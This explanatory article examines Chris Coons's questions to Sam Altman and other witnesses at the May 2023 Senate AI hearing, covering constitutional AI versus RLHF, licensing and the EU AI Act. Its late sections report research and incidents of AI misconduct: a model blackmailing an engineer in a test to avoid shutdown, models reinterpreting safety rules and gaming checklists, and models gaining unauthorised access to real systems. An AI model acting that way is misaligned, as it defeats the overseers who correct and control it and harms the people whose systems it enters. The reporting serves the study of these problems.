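# Chris Coons's questions to Sam Altman at the May 2023 Senate hearing on AI oversight

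## The hearing and the order of Coons's questions

On May 16, 2023, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a hearing on how Congress should regulate artificial intelligence. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Three witnesses testified under oath for almost three hours. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows thirteen senators questioning them in seven-minute rounds. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, was the seventh senator to speak. He asked how developers should teach a model to avoid harmful answers, what kind of law the United States should write, and which international body should bring governments together.

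The best-known witness was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He asked Congress to consider requiring developers to hold a revocable government license to build or release AI models above some threshold. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked for what IBM calls "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk rather than the technology itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of current AI methods, wanted independent scientists to examine systems before their wide release and a cabinet-level agency, with an international counterpart, to oversee the field.

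Blumenthal began by playing a recording of what seemed to be his own voice, warning of what happens when technology outpaces regulation. He then said that software had cloned the voice from his floor speeches, and that ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. He called the result impressive but worried that the same tools could have produced an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender in his voice.

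Most of the people in the room had known this technology for only a few months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March, after what Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described as more than six months of evaluation and improvement. That spring an open letter, which Marcus signed, had called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Altman told Hawley that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, but that safety standards and audits mattered more than a pause of fixed length. About a week before the hearing, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had published a "constitution", the written principles it trains its chatbot Claude to follow. The timing may explain how the subject reached Coons's notes, though he never mentioned Anthropic.

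Coons had chaired the subcommittee in the previous Congress. By May 2023 he was an ordinary member of it and chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on intellectual property instead. He ended his turn by announcing that the intellectual property subcommittee would hold hearings in June and July on what AI meant for patents and copyrights.

### The opening statement and the comparison with social media

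Coons opened his turn with a statement on the benefits and risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. He said it could make people more efficient, help them learn new skills and widen their creativity. It could also give wildly wrong information in an authoritative tone, impersonate people's loved ones, encourage self-destructive behaviour, and shape public opinion and the outcome of elections. Most of these points had already come up that morning. Marcus had described a chatbot that seemed to have played a part in a suicide, and Hawley and Klobuchar had both spent much of their time on elections.

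Coons then said that Congress had "demonstrably failed" to enact meaningful regulation of social media companies, and that this had led to serious harms that nobody yet fully understood. He argued that Congress must not be as late with generative AI, because its consequences, good and bad, "will exceed those of social media by orders of magnitude."

Blumenthal, Graham and Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, had drawn a similar lesson before Coons. Durbin traced the mistake to Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. He said Congress had meant to give a young industry time to develop, and that he was not happy with the outcome.

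The witnesses were less sure that the comparison holds. Altman had told Klobuchar that "this is not social media" because one person uses ChatGPT to write something and can check or change the result, even if that result then spreads through social networks. Marcus, answering Graham, similarly distinguished reproducing content from generating it. Both distinctions matter for liability rules because they concern how a harm comes about and who should answer for it. They weaken Coons's argument much less, because it is about timing. A legislature can be late to regulate two different technologies for the same reasons, and Marcus had said in his opening remarks that "we acted too slowly with social media."

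The phrase "orders of magnitude" is harder to defend. Literally, it means at least a hundredfold, and Coons gave no way to measure the consequences. It is best read as an expression of urgency.

His complaint about Congress has held up better. Blumenthal had named the Kids Online Safety Act as one attempt to repair the damage from social media. In August 2026, more than three years after the hearing, a Senate panel voted unanimously to send that bill to the Senate floor, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026). The House had by then passed its own bill, and the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

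### The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

Coons also returned to a failed effort of his own, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which Klobuchar had asked Marcus about a few minutes earlier. The bill, which Coons had sponsored with Klobuchar and the Louisiana Republican Bill Cassidy, would let outsiders study what happens inside social media companies. Coons had announced a draft in December 2021 with Klobuchar and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican (Hendrix, 2021, *Document*). The four senators formally introduced the bill on December 21, 2022.

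A researcher submits a project to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that assesses research proposals. If the foundation approves it, the platform must supply the data the project needs, subject to privacy protections. A company that refused would face enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, and might lose its immunity under Section 230, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons in *Senator Coons, colleagues introduce legislation to provide public with transparency* (2022). Losing that immunity would be a severe penalty for a company whose business consists of other people's posts.

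Even without a request from a researcher, platforms would have to maintain a library of the advertisements they run and release content moderation statistics, data about viral posts, and descriptions of the algorithms that rank and recommend content. Researchers who automatically collect public posts would be protected from lawsuits if they followed privacy safeguards. The 2023 version would cover platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States, according to MediaPost's *Senators Reintroduce Bill Requiring Platforms To Share Data With Researchers*.

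At the hearing Coons said the bill would open up the platforms' "underlying algorithms", which slightly overstates it. The bill deals mostly with data, and it covers descriptions of ranking algorithms rather than the algorithms themselves. But his description fit the argument he made to the witnesses, that Congress had struggled even to understand the technology and had to understand it before regulating it responsibly.

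The bill's opponents include NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, which objected during one of the bill's reintroductions that it would make users' data less secure. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, warned of dozens of breaches like that of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data through a researcher's app, and pointed out that hackers can steal data from even a well-meaning researcher. The sponsors' safeguards, which are the foundation's review and the privacy conditions, would limit who holds the data but cannot rule out a breach.

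The bill was not pending on the day of the hearing. The 2022 version had lapsed when the old Congress ended, about two weeks after its introduction. Coons reintroduced it on June 8, three weeks after citing it to the witnesses. *Senator Coons, colleagues introduce legislation to increase transparency around social media platforms* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2023) lists Blumenthal among the new sponsors, along with the Republicans John Cornyn and Mitt Romney.

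That version did not become law either. In September 2025 Coons was still complaining that the platforms "have all the data" while families and policymakers have no way to see it (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). He and Cassidy tried again that December with the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The core of the bill had hardly changed, and still consisted of approval by the foundation, standing disclosures by the platforms, and legal protection for researchers, according to the summary in *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026).

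### Three questions and an omission

After the statement, Coons asked each witness one question, first about the training of a single model, then about national law, and then about diplomacy.

Coons asked Altman whether it would be more effective to give a model a set of principles than to train it on every kind of harmful content. He was referring to constitutional AI, a training method in which a model uses a written list of principles to criticise, revise and rank its own answers, so that developers need fewer human labels. In reply, Altman brought up the usual alternative in 2023, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the answers that human raters prefer, usually through a second model that predicts their preferences.

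Coons asked Montgomery what approach Congress should take to legislation, and whether the European Union, whose draft AI Act sorted AI products by level of risk, was heading in the right direction. He asked Marcus which international body was best placed to convene countries on common standards, and suggested the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments, as a precedent.

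The witnesses got very unequal shares of Coons's time. Coons had two and a half minutes left when he interrupted Altman to bring him back to the question. Montgomery and Marcus had only the time left after Altman finished, plus a small overrun for which Coons apologised to the chairman.

Coons never asked a witness whether the government should license AI, although licensing was the most concrete proposal of the day. Lindsey Graham, the South Carolina Republican who spoke immediately before him, had just asked Altman and Montgomery that question, and had asked all three witnesses about a new agency. Coons may have seen no reason to repeat it. The agency came up during his turn only because Montgomery returned to it, and he responded by remarking on the weakness of existing regulators, without taking a position on licensing.

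Coons did not return to licensing later in the hearing either. After the first round, Blumenthal asked further questions, followed by Hawley and Cory Booker of New Jersey, and the session then closed. Senators could still send written questions, and the printed record contains some from Durbin, Blumenthal, John Kennedy of Louisiana and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, but none from Coons. The hearing therefore does not show whether he supported or opposed licensing.

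### Reception and the two transcripts

Of Coons's questions, specialists noticed the one to Altman. Michael Depp, a research associate at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found it heartening that senators were "genuinely engaging with the technology", and gave Coons's interest in constitutional AI as his example. CNAS (2023) published his comment with other staff reactions the day after the hearing. Depp was less impressed by some of the comparisons with earlier technological revolutions. He also feared that, as with social media and cybersecurity, everyone would agree that AI poses a threat but not on what the threat is.

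Archer Amon (2023), in *Decoding the Discussion*, a June 23 article for the newsletter Last Week in AI, went further and credited Coons with "the most in-depth knowledge" of how developers train AI systems. Amon presented the question as a choice between constitutional AI and RLHF. Coons had not used the term RLHF, but had spoken more loosely of people identifying harmful content and then training the algorithm to avoid it. Two short compliments are a limited reception, and both are for knowing that the method existed, which does not establish whether the contrast Coons drew was sound.

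Amon's article also places Coons in Connecticut. The same mistake appears in the rush transcript that Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, posted on the day of the hearing with a warning to check quotations against the video. The official text, which the Government Publishing Office printed in 2024, is edited and has fewer false starts and repeated words. The two versions also differ in small ways in Coons's turn. The rush transcript has "orders of magnitudes" and renders the climate panel's initials as "I P C A". It merges Coons's warning about his remaining time with Altman's reply, attributes Marcus's parting offer of help to Coons, and omits the apology for running over.

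Most of these slips are harmless, but one affects the meaning of Altman's answer. In the rush version, he wants to give "people in our institutions" time to come to grips with AI. The official version has "people and our institutions", which includes the general public. The official wording is the better one to quote, and it matches Altman's written testimony, which says that people and institutions both need time to adjust.

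## Written principles or labelled examples: the exchange with Sam Altman

Coons began with OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment (releasing successive models to the public so that society and the company learn from their use). He told Altman the fundamental question in that process is how OpenAI decides whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". He then turned to constitutional AI and asked whether giving a model values or principles, which he also called rules, would be more effective than training it on every potential kind of harmful content.

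Altman called it a great question but first explained why OpenAI releases its models at all. People find them useful, he said, and the public, institutions and legislators also need time to understand the technology and decide what rules it requires. He said that building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well, so OpenAI released its systems while they were "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect". Each model had to meet "a bar of safety" first, and the company had spent well over six months on GPT-4 after training finished. Altman was starting to say that even some of OpenAI's biggest critics had praised its progress when Coons, short of time, cut in to ask whether a constitutional model "would be worth it."

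Altman said that giving models values "up front" was extremely important and that RLHF was "another way of doing that same thing." Whether the data came from people or from a machine, he said, the developer was telling the model which values to reflect, or setting the wide bounds of what society allows and letting each user choose a position within them. He added that policymakers and the world needed the tools to choose the values and have them implemented.

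### What Altman left unanswered

Altman confirmed that a bar exists and said how long the testing took, but in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official text he names no result that would have stopped the release of GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had used those months for "deciding also what the standards were going to be", so the company was setting the bar while it was measuring the model against it. That may be unavoidable with a new kind of product, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the standard was demanding or just convenient for the company.

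Altman's written testimony gives more figures. When asked for content that OpenAI's policies disallow, GPT-4 refused more than 99% of the time. The testimony gives no minimum rate for release, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would have held the model back at 95%. Altman also discussed with other senators whether the law should set such tests before release, and he was in favour.

Coons had asked Altman to compare the two methods. Altman said that both can give a model values, but he did not say which works better.

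Altman's digression was still relevant to Coons's question. In his written testimony, he conceded that OpenAI cannot anticipate every abuse or failure of its models, the same difficulty that made Coons doubt that a model could be trained on every kind of harm. Altman's remedy was to release a model, watch what people do with it and fix what goes wrong. Coons was asking about a different remedy, a general standard that a model could apply to cases nobody had foreseen. The two are compatible, but a company that relies on release discovers some harms only after they have reached the public.

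### One request, two training methods

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced the method, uses this request as its illustration, and the same request can illustrate RLHF.

In RLHF, the chatbot writes two answers to the request. One might recommend an app for breaking into the network and the other might decline. A human rater marks the second as better. Raters do this for tens of thousands of pairs on many subjects, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Training adjusts the reward model until the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one a rater would pick. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer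 adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The rater picks an answer without giving a reason. The rater may have preferred the refusal because hacking is illegal, because it invades the neighbour's privacy, or because the refusal was more politely written. The reward model learns a pattern from thousands of such choices, and the developer finds out later which pattern it learned.

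Constitutional AI begins with a model that is already helpful. In one example, a user asks how to hack into someone's wifi, and the model names an app that can do it. The developer asks the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and the model replies that the hacking invades the person's privacy and may be against the law. The developer then asks for a rewrite, and the new answer advises against the hacking and mentions the legal risk. This cycle can run several times, each time with a principle drawn at random from the list. Finally, the developer trains a fresh model to give the revised answers directly.

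The second stage closely resembles RLHF. The new model writes two answers to the wifi request, and another model chooses between them, A or B, according to a principle, such as picking what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The probabilities it assigns to A and B become the label, so the label reflects how close the choice was. These model-generated labels train the reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

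### The 2022 experiment

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for each stage and applied them to 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these while trying to bait earlier models, and a language model generated the rest. The answer to each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision. In the second stage, the feedback model made one comparison per prompt, and no human labelled any answer as harmful or harmless.

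The experiment still used human labels. The model that wrote the critiques had learned to be helpful through RLHF, and the reward model learned partly from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, which made up more than four in ten of its comparisons.

The method still needed a very large supply of harmful requests, which matters for the way Coons put his question. The team generated another 491,142 for the reinforcement learning. The principles replaced human judgment of each answer, but the team still had to come up with things that could go wrong, though a model now did most of that work.

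The team then had crowdworkers talk to the finished models and choose between their answers, in more than 18,000 comparisons. At a given level of helpfulness, the fully trained constitutional models were less harmful than the models trained with human feedback. They were also almost never evasive and explained why they would not help, whereas the older models tended to give a stock refusal. A model that had completed only the first stage, learning from the revisions, was more harmful than one trained with human feedback to be harmless.

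The comparison somewhat favoured the newer models, because Anthropic had told crowdworkers in this test to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The older models had learned from workers who were asked only to pick the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasion. Part of the improvement may therefore come from this change in instructions, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. But the result also illustrates their complaint about RLHF, because the older models learned to be evasive from the labels, without anyone at Anthropic having decided that they should be.

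The constitutional models also had faults. With too much training, they became preachy or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. The critiques were often inaccurate, even when the revision improved the answer. A longer list of principles did not raise the revised answers' harmlessness scores.

### How far RLHF is "that same thing"

Altman's remark is a fair description of how the two methods work. Both train a reward model on comparisons and then use reinforcement learning, and Bai and colleagues call their work an extension of RLHF. His phrase "synthetic data or human-generated data" also correctly identifies the main technical difference, which is where the data comes from.

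It does not address whether anyone can read the standard. Tens of thousands of labels contain a standard of a sort, but nobody can work out what it is by reading them, even if the company publishes them all. Sixteen written principles take a few minutes to read, and a critic can object to a specific one. The principles are also easier to change. When the models turned out too accusatory, the team rewrote some principles to discourage it, whereas RLHF would have required new labels. This difference may matter more to a legislator than a few points of measured harmlessness, because people need to be able to read a standard before they can argue about who should write it.

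The advantage has limits. RLHF also starts from a text, since human raters use their own judgement to apply written instructions. In constitutional AI a model applies the principles instead, and reading them doesn't reveal how it applied "ethical" in a particular comparison. Bai and colleagues warned that automating supervision in this way could obscure decisions as well as clarify them.

OpenAI's own product already combined the two approaches. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published two months before the hearing, describes RLHF and acknowledges that models can still misbehave after it, partly because the instructions to labellers were not specific enough. Some models gave advice on committing crimes, while others refused innocent requests. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 replied that it could not help people obtain illegal or harmful products.

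To fix this, OpenAI added written rules. A copy of GPT-4 used a rubric written by people to classify the chatbot's answer as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a poor style (such as a rambling one), an answer with disallowed content, or a safe answer that did not refuse. OpenAI rewarded the chatbot for refusing harmful prompts in the desired style and for answering prompts known to be safe. The later GPT-4 suggested tobacco shops and duty-free stores, with a warning about smoking. Together with OpenAI's other safety work, the rules made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

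When Coons asked whether principles would work better than labelled examples, Altman could have answered directly that OpenAI was using both, but he did not. His written testimony was no clearer, as it called human feedback OpenAI's "primary method" for shaping GPT-4 after its initial training. OpenAI kept working with written rules after the hearing. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) breaks written policies into short propositions that a model can check one by one. Its sample policy separates requests the model should refuse outright from those it should answer, such as a neutral remark about a country's suicide rate.

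### Marcus on labelled examples

Marcus took up the subject of the exchange twice in the next 15 minutes, though nobody had asked him to comment on it. John Kennedy, the senator who followed Coons, asked each witness for three concrete reforms. Marcus's third was public funding for work on things such as an "AI constitution" and "AI that can reason about what it's doing". He did not want to rely on current technology, which he thought was poor at behaving ethically and honestly.

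Marcus gave his reasons to Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, who had asked whether a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest would count as harmful content. He said nobody yet knew how to make a machine understand everything that harm can mean. Developers collected labelled examples and had the system check whether a new case resembled them, which he called "not broad enough".

That is a sharper form of Coons's worry, and a better argument for principles than the saving in human labour. But it is not an endorsement of constitutional AI as Anthropic practised it in 2023. Marcus thought that a real understanding of harm might require new technology. A model that grades its own answers against a list of principles is still the technology he was criticising, and if it answers without understanding harm, it may grade without that understanding too.

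### The evidence by late 2026

Coons's question can be answered better now than in 2023. Principles do seem to improve a model's behavior more than examples of good conduct alone. But developers get the most out of principles by using them to write better examples, so it was a mistake to present principles as a replacement for examples.

The principles have meanwhile grown into long documents. Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on what it wants Claude to be, and says its other guidance and training should be consistent with the document. The text is 20,000 words long and is used in both supervised training and reinforcement learning, according to an episode of the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* with the head of the Anthropic team responsible for Claude's character (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, relies more on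 explicit rules and less on explained values and judgement. Coons had used "principles", "values" and "rules" as if they were interchangeable, and much of the current research is about the differences between them.

A failure at Anthropic prompted the most direct comparison. Claude 4 would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario to avoid being shut down, even though Anthropic had published a constitution for Claude two years earlier. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed this to gaps in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat and hardly covered models acting on their own with software tools. They tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, whose misconduct rate averaged 22% across three such tests.

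The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate of misconduct only to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethical obligations, the rate fell to about 3%, although the AI behaved equally well in both sets. Nearly three times as much of this improved data lowered it to about 1%. Yet training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. This is a problem for regulators, because a developer could improve a model's test score this way while leaving its behaviour elsewhere much the same.

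A set of conversations about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of transcripts also cut the misconduct rate to about 1%, and the resulting model did better in a broader audit. In these conversations, a user facing the dilemma asks for advice, and the AI replies in line with the constitution. The most important step in preparing them was having Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%. The procedure is recognisably the critique and revision of 2022, applied to harder questions.

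Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well, none of them about blackmail. The model's blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%. They concluded that teaching principles can work better than using demonstrations alone, and that doing both appears to work best.

A small experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), reported in *Model Spec Midtraining*, helps to explain why. They gave two copies of a model different documents to learn from. One set attributed a preference for cream cheese over Brie to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American ones. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards the first preferred cheaper items in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The examples were the same, so what each model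 learned from them depended on the stated reason, which was missing from the rater's judgement in the wifi case.

The same team then tested corporate scenarios in which a model discovers that it may be replaced. Documents about the principles, followed by demonstrations, cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Demonstrations with written reasoning but without the documents cut it to 48% in the first model and 14% in the second. With far more demonstrations, however, the second model reached nearly the same level without the documents, so their advantage may be partly that they reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

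Li and colleagues also found that models trained on five bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. One model did so in 20% of cases, but the rate fell to 2% when the rules came with reasons and to 12% when they came with detailed subrules. Both additions also reduced misconduct overall, so the result is stronger evidence for explaining rules than for choosing Anthropic's style of document over OpenAI's.

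These two studies come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and the company has an obvious interest in the method it invented. Evidence from elsewhere is less direct and less favourable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on a model trained by reinforcement learning to satisfy written checklists. With one AI judge, its answers covered 5.5 points more of the checklist than the untrained model's, but scored 28.1 points lower on criteria from physicians. The model had learned to satisfy the checklist's wording at the expense of its purpose. Better-organised checklists recovered some of the loss, but a written standard is as open to gaming as a human rater is.

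Anthropic's researchers have become cautious too. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Bai and colleagues had hoped that written reasoning would let people check how a model reaches its decisions. But Lindsey reports that the recent Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

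In the summer of 2026, Claude models being tested without their usual cybersecurity safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and "motivated reasoning". The motivated reasoning looks similar to what Li and colleagues saw in models that had learned their rules and argued their way around them.

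## A licence, a new agency or existing regulators: the exchange with Christina Montgomery

A company that trains its model on written principles can also rewrite those principles, and it decides for itself when the model is ready for release. Nearly everyone at the hearing wanted someone outside the company to have a say in these decisions, but they disagreed about whether that should be a new agency, existing regulators or the courts. Coons joined this argument halfway through, when he asked Montgomery what kind of law Congress should write.

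### What the witnesses and senators proposed

Altman described his plan most fully to Kennedy. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", could revoke licences, and would enforce safety standards. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, for instance to see whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's control. Independent experts would check the results. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules, and he replied that he loved his current job.

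Altman meant the licence for future models, not those of 2023. He told Hirono that the need would come with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and that this might take a long time. A law on those terms might not have covered any product then on the market, which made it easy for OpenAI to support. That doesn't show that Altman was insincere, but his request would have burdened the company less than it seemed to.

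Marcus told Durbin that existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could respond in some ways, but that AI posed so many risks, and required so much expertise and coordination, that it needed a Cabinet-level body working on it full time. Under his proposal, a developer would have to present a safety case before releasing a product to roughly 100 million people. A safety case is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough to release. He modelled this on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes drug companies show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. The new body would also monitor products after release and could recall them.

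His example of a product that needed such review was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. Developers outside OpenAI built it a few weeks after OpenAI released plugins, which connect ChatGPT to outside tools. The example is a better argument for Marcus's monitoring and recall powers than for a licence, because nobody reviewing GPT-4 before its release could have examined a program that did not yet exist.

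Graham compared AI to nuclear power. Nobody can build a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, he said, and the commission also governs how the owner builds it. He thought a company would behave better if an agency could put it out of business. Welch returned to the comparison near the end of the first round, and Altman called it "a great analogy." It works well for Graham's point about incentives but less well for inspection, because engineers know how a reactor can fail, whereas Marcus had told the senators that even the makers of AI systems "don't entirely understand how they work."

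Montgomery's proposal for precision regulation had four parts. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, and the law would define those uses. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, companies would also have to test for bias and other harms and attest to the testing. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency for the technology, she said, "I don't think so." When he asked about licences for AI tools, she said, "some of them, potentially, yes."

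She conceded more to Booker, who pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked whether she could imagine a specific, nimble agency for AI as well. She answered, "Oh, absolutely." When he asked whether Congress should work out the right design, she said yes, but still described the task as giving government the skills and resources to regulate "the uses of the technology".

### The objections

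Hirono made the best case against regulating by use. She said someone can ask an AI tool for a joke and then ask the same tool for something that amounts to election fraud. Her time ran out before Montgomery could answer. Montgomery came closest to a reply a few minutes later, when she told Alex Padilla of California that government should regulate AI "where it's touching people and society". That rule is workable for a bank's credit software, because the bank has chosen the use and can test for it. But users of a general chatbot choose the use as they type, so a regulator can examine only the developer beforehand. Hirono also had doubts about licensing. She could not imagine a scheme that covered something so vast, and she noted that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without one.

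Hawley distrusted agencies because, he said, they "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He proposed instead a new federal right to sue AI companies, including through class actions. Altman thought people could already sue OpenAI. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but said that they can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, such as how to treat billions of pieces of misinformation from one source. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is itself powerful, and gave the example of a $100 billion suit against IBM.

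Both had a point. Hawley's remedy suits harms with an identifiable victim, such as a patient who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice. It works much less well for election misinformation, because no single voter can easily prove an injury. Montgomery added that companies are already liable for discrimination in lending or hiring, whether or not an AI tool made the decision.

Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, objected that new agencies would need money and scientific expertise. Without them, he warned, Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies' scientists would still "run circles around them". He said he could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. His objection applies equally to existing regulators, so it does not favour Montgomery's side of the argument.

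Altman and Marcus both warned that regulation could hurt small firms. Altman told Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, because a burden that OpenAI could carry might be too much for a start-up. He also feared that regulation could slow American companies while China moved ahead. Marcus worried about something like "greenwashing", with rules that achieve little except keeping small competitors out. Exempting smaller developers is the obvious remedy, but Altman admitted that a smaller model can still do great harm.

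### Coons and Montgomery

After some remarks about Chinese AI and democracy, Coons told Montgomery that all three witnesses considered election manipulation one of the highest-risk uses of AI, and an entirely predictable one. He asked what approach Congress should take and whether the EU's direction was the right one.

Montgomery said that the EU's draft AI Act was "very consistent" with precision regulation, because it regulated the technology in context. For any algorithm used in elections, she would require disclosure of the data behind it and of how well the model performed. Returning to the question of an agency, she said that she did not want to delay action on real risks, and that existing authorities had said they could regulate AI in their own fields. She added that many of the issues spanned several fields, which was awkward for her defence of separate regulators, since Marcus had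 cited the need for coordination as a reason for a single agency.

Coons interrupted to say that the existing bodies were "under resourced" and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery agreed three times before he finished, with "Yes," "Absolutely" and "Correct," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Coons added that Congress had failed to pass a data privacy law, although industry had been asking for one, and then turned to Marcus.

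The concession weakened her case, because speed was her main argument for relying on existing regulators. If they lack powers or staff, Congress has to pass a law or provide money before they can act. Creating a new agency would probably still take longer, so her argument kept some force. Coons's remark does not amount to an endorsement of Altman's plan, because he may have wanted to strengthen existing regulators instead.

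### What the EU enacted

Montgomery's description matched the law as the European Commission, the EU's executive, first proposed it in 2021, but was out of date by the day of the hearing. Five days earlier, committees of the European Parliament had voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, the general systems on which other companies build products. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 regulates both uses and models.

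The Act's rules on use ban some applications and impose duties on high-risk ones. The high-risk list includes systems intended to influence an election or the way people vote, which is close to what Coons and Montgomery had discussed. But a general chatbot isn't intended for that purpose, even if someone uses it that way. Hirono raised this objection, and the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models partly addresses it.

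Under that chapter, developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. For models with "systemic risk", they must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The EU went further than Montgomery wanted, since it regulates the technology itself, but it did not adopt Altman's licence, so developers can still release a model without the Commission's permission.

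### Where to draw the line

Ossoff asked Altman to define what a licensing law would cover. Altman said the easiest way, though perhaps not the best, was a compute threshold, so that the law would apply to models trained with more than a set number of calculations. The threshold would have to come down as developers found more efficient algorithms.

The arithmetic shows how quickly. Suppose that Congress had put the line at 10^26 operations. This is a realistic figure: President Biden used it in an October 2023 order, since revoked, that made developers report their largest training runs, and California adopted it in a 2025 law. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Training that took 10^26 operations at the start would then take 10^26 ÷ 6^t operations after t years:

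| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years, a developer could reach the same ability with less than half a percent of the original computation. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would no longer cover a model with that ability after about 15 months. Congress could keep lowering its threshold, but at 4.6 × 10^23 it would start to cover the small companies and researchers that Altman wanted to leave alone.

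Some of the most advanced models may fall below a fixed line of 10^26 operations, even though the leading companies spend more on computing each year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

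Altman told Ossoff that he would prefer to define the threshold by what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents or "persuade, manipulate, influence" people. Capability thresholds do not go out of date in the same way, but a developer can test a model only after at least part of its training, so an agency might learn too late that the developer had needed a licence to build it. The persuasion threshold is also very low. Marcus had just cited research in which chatbots with opinions changed their users' views, so that threshold might have covered GPT-4, which Altman thought needed no licence.

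### Altman after 2023

In May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee against requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model. This seems inconsistent with the tests before release that he had recommended to Kennedy. Even if he had always meant the licence for more powerful systems still to come, the models of 2025 were closer to those systems than GPT-4 had been, so by that reasoning the case for a licence should have grown stronger.

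In November 2026, Altman again asked for limits. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. That condition resembles Marcus's safety case, but an agreement among companies does not by itself give any government the power to refuse permission.

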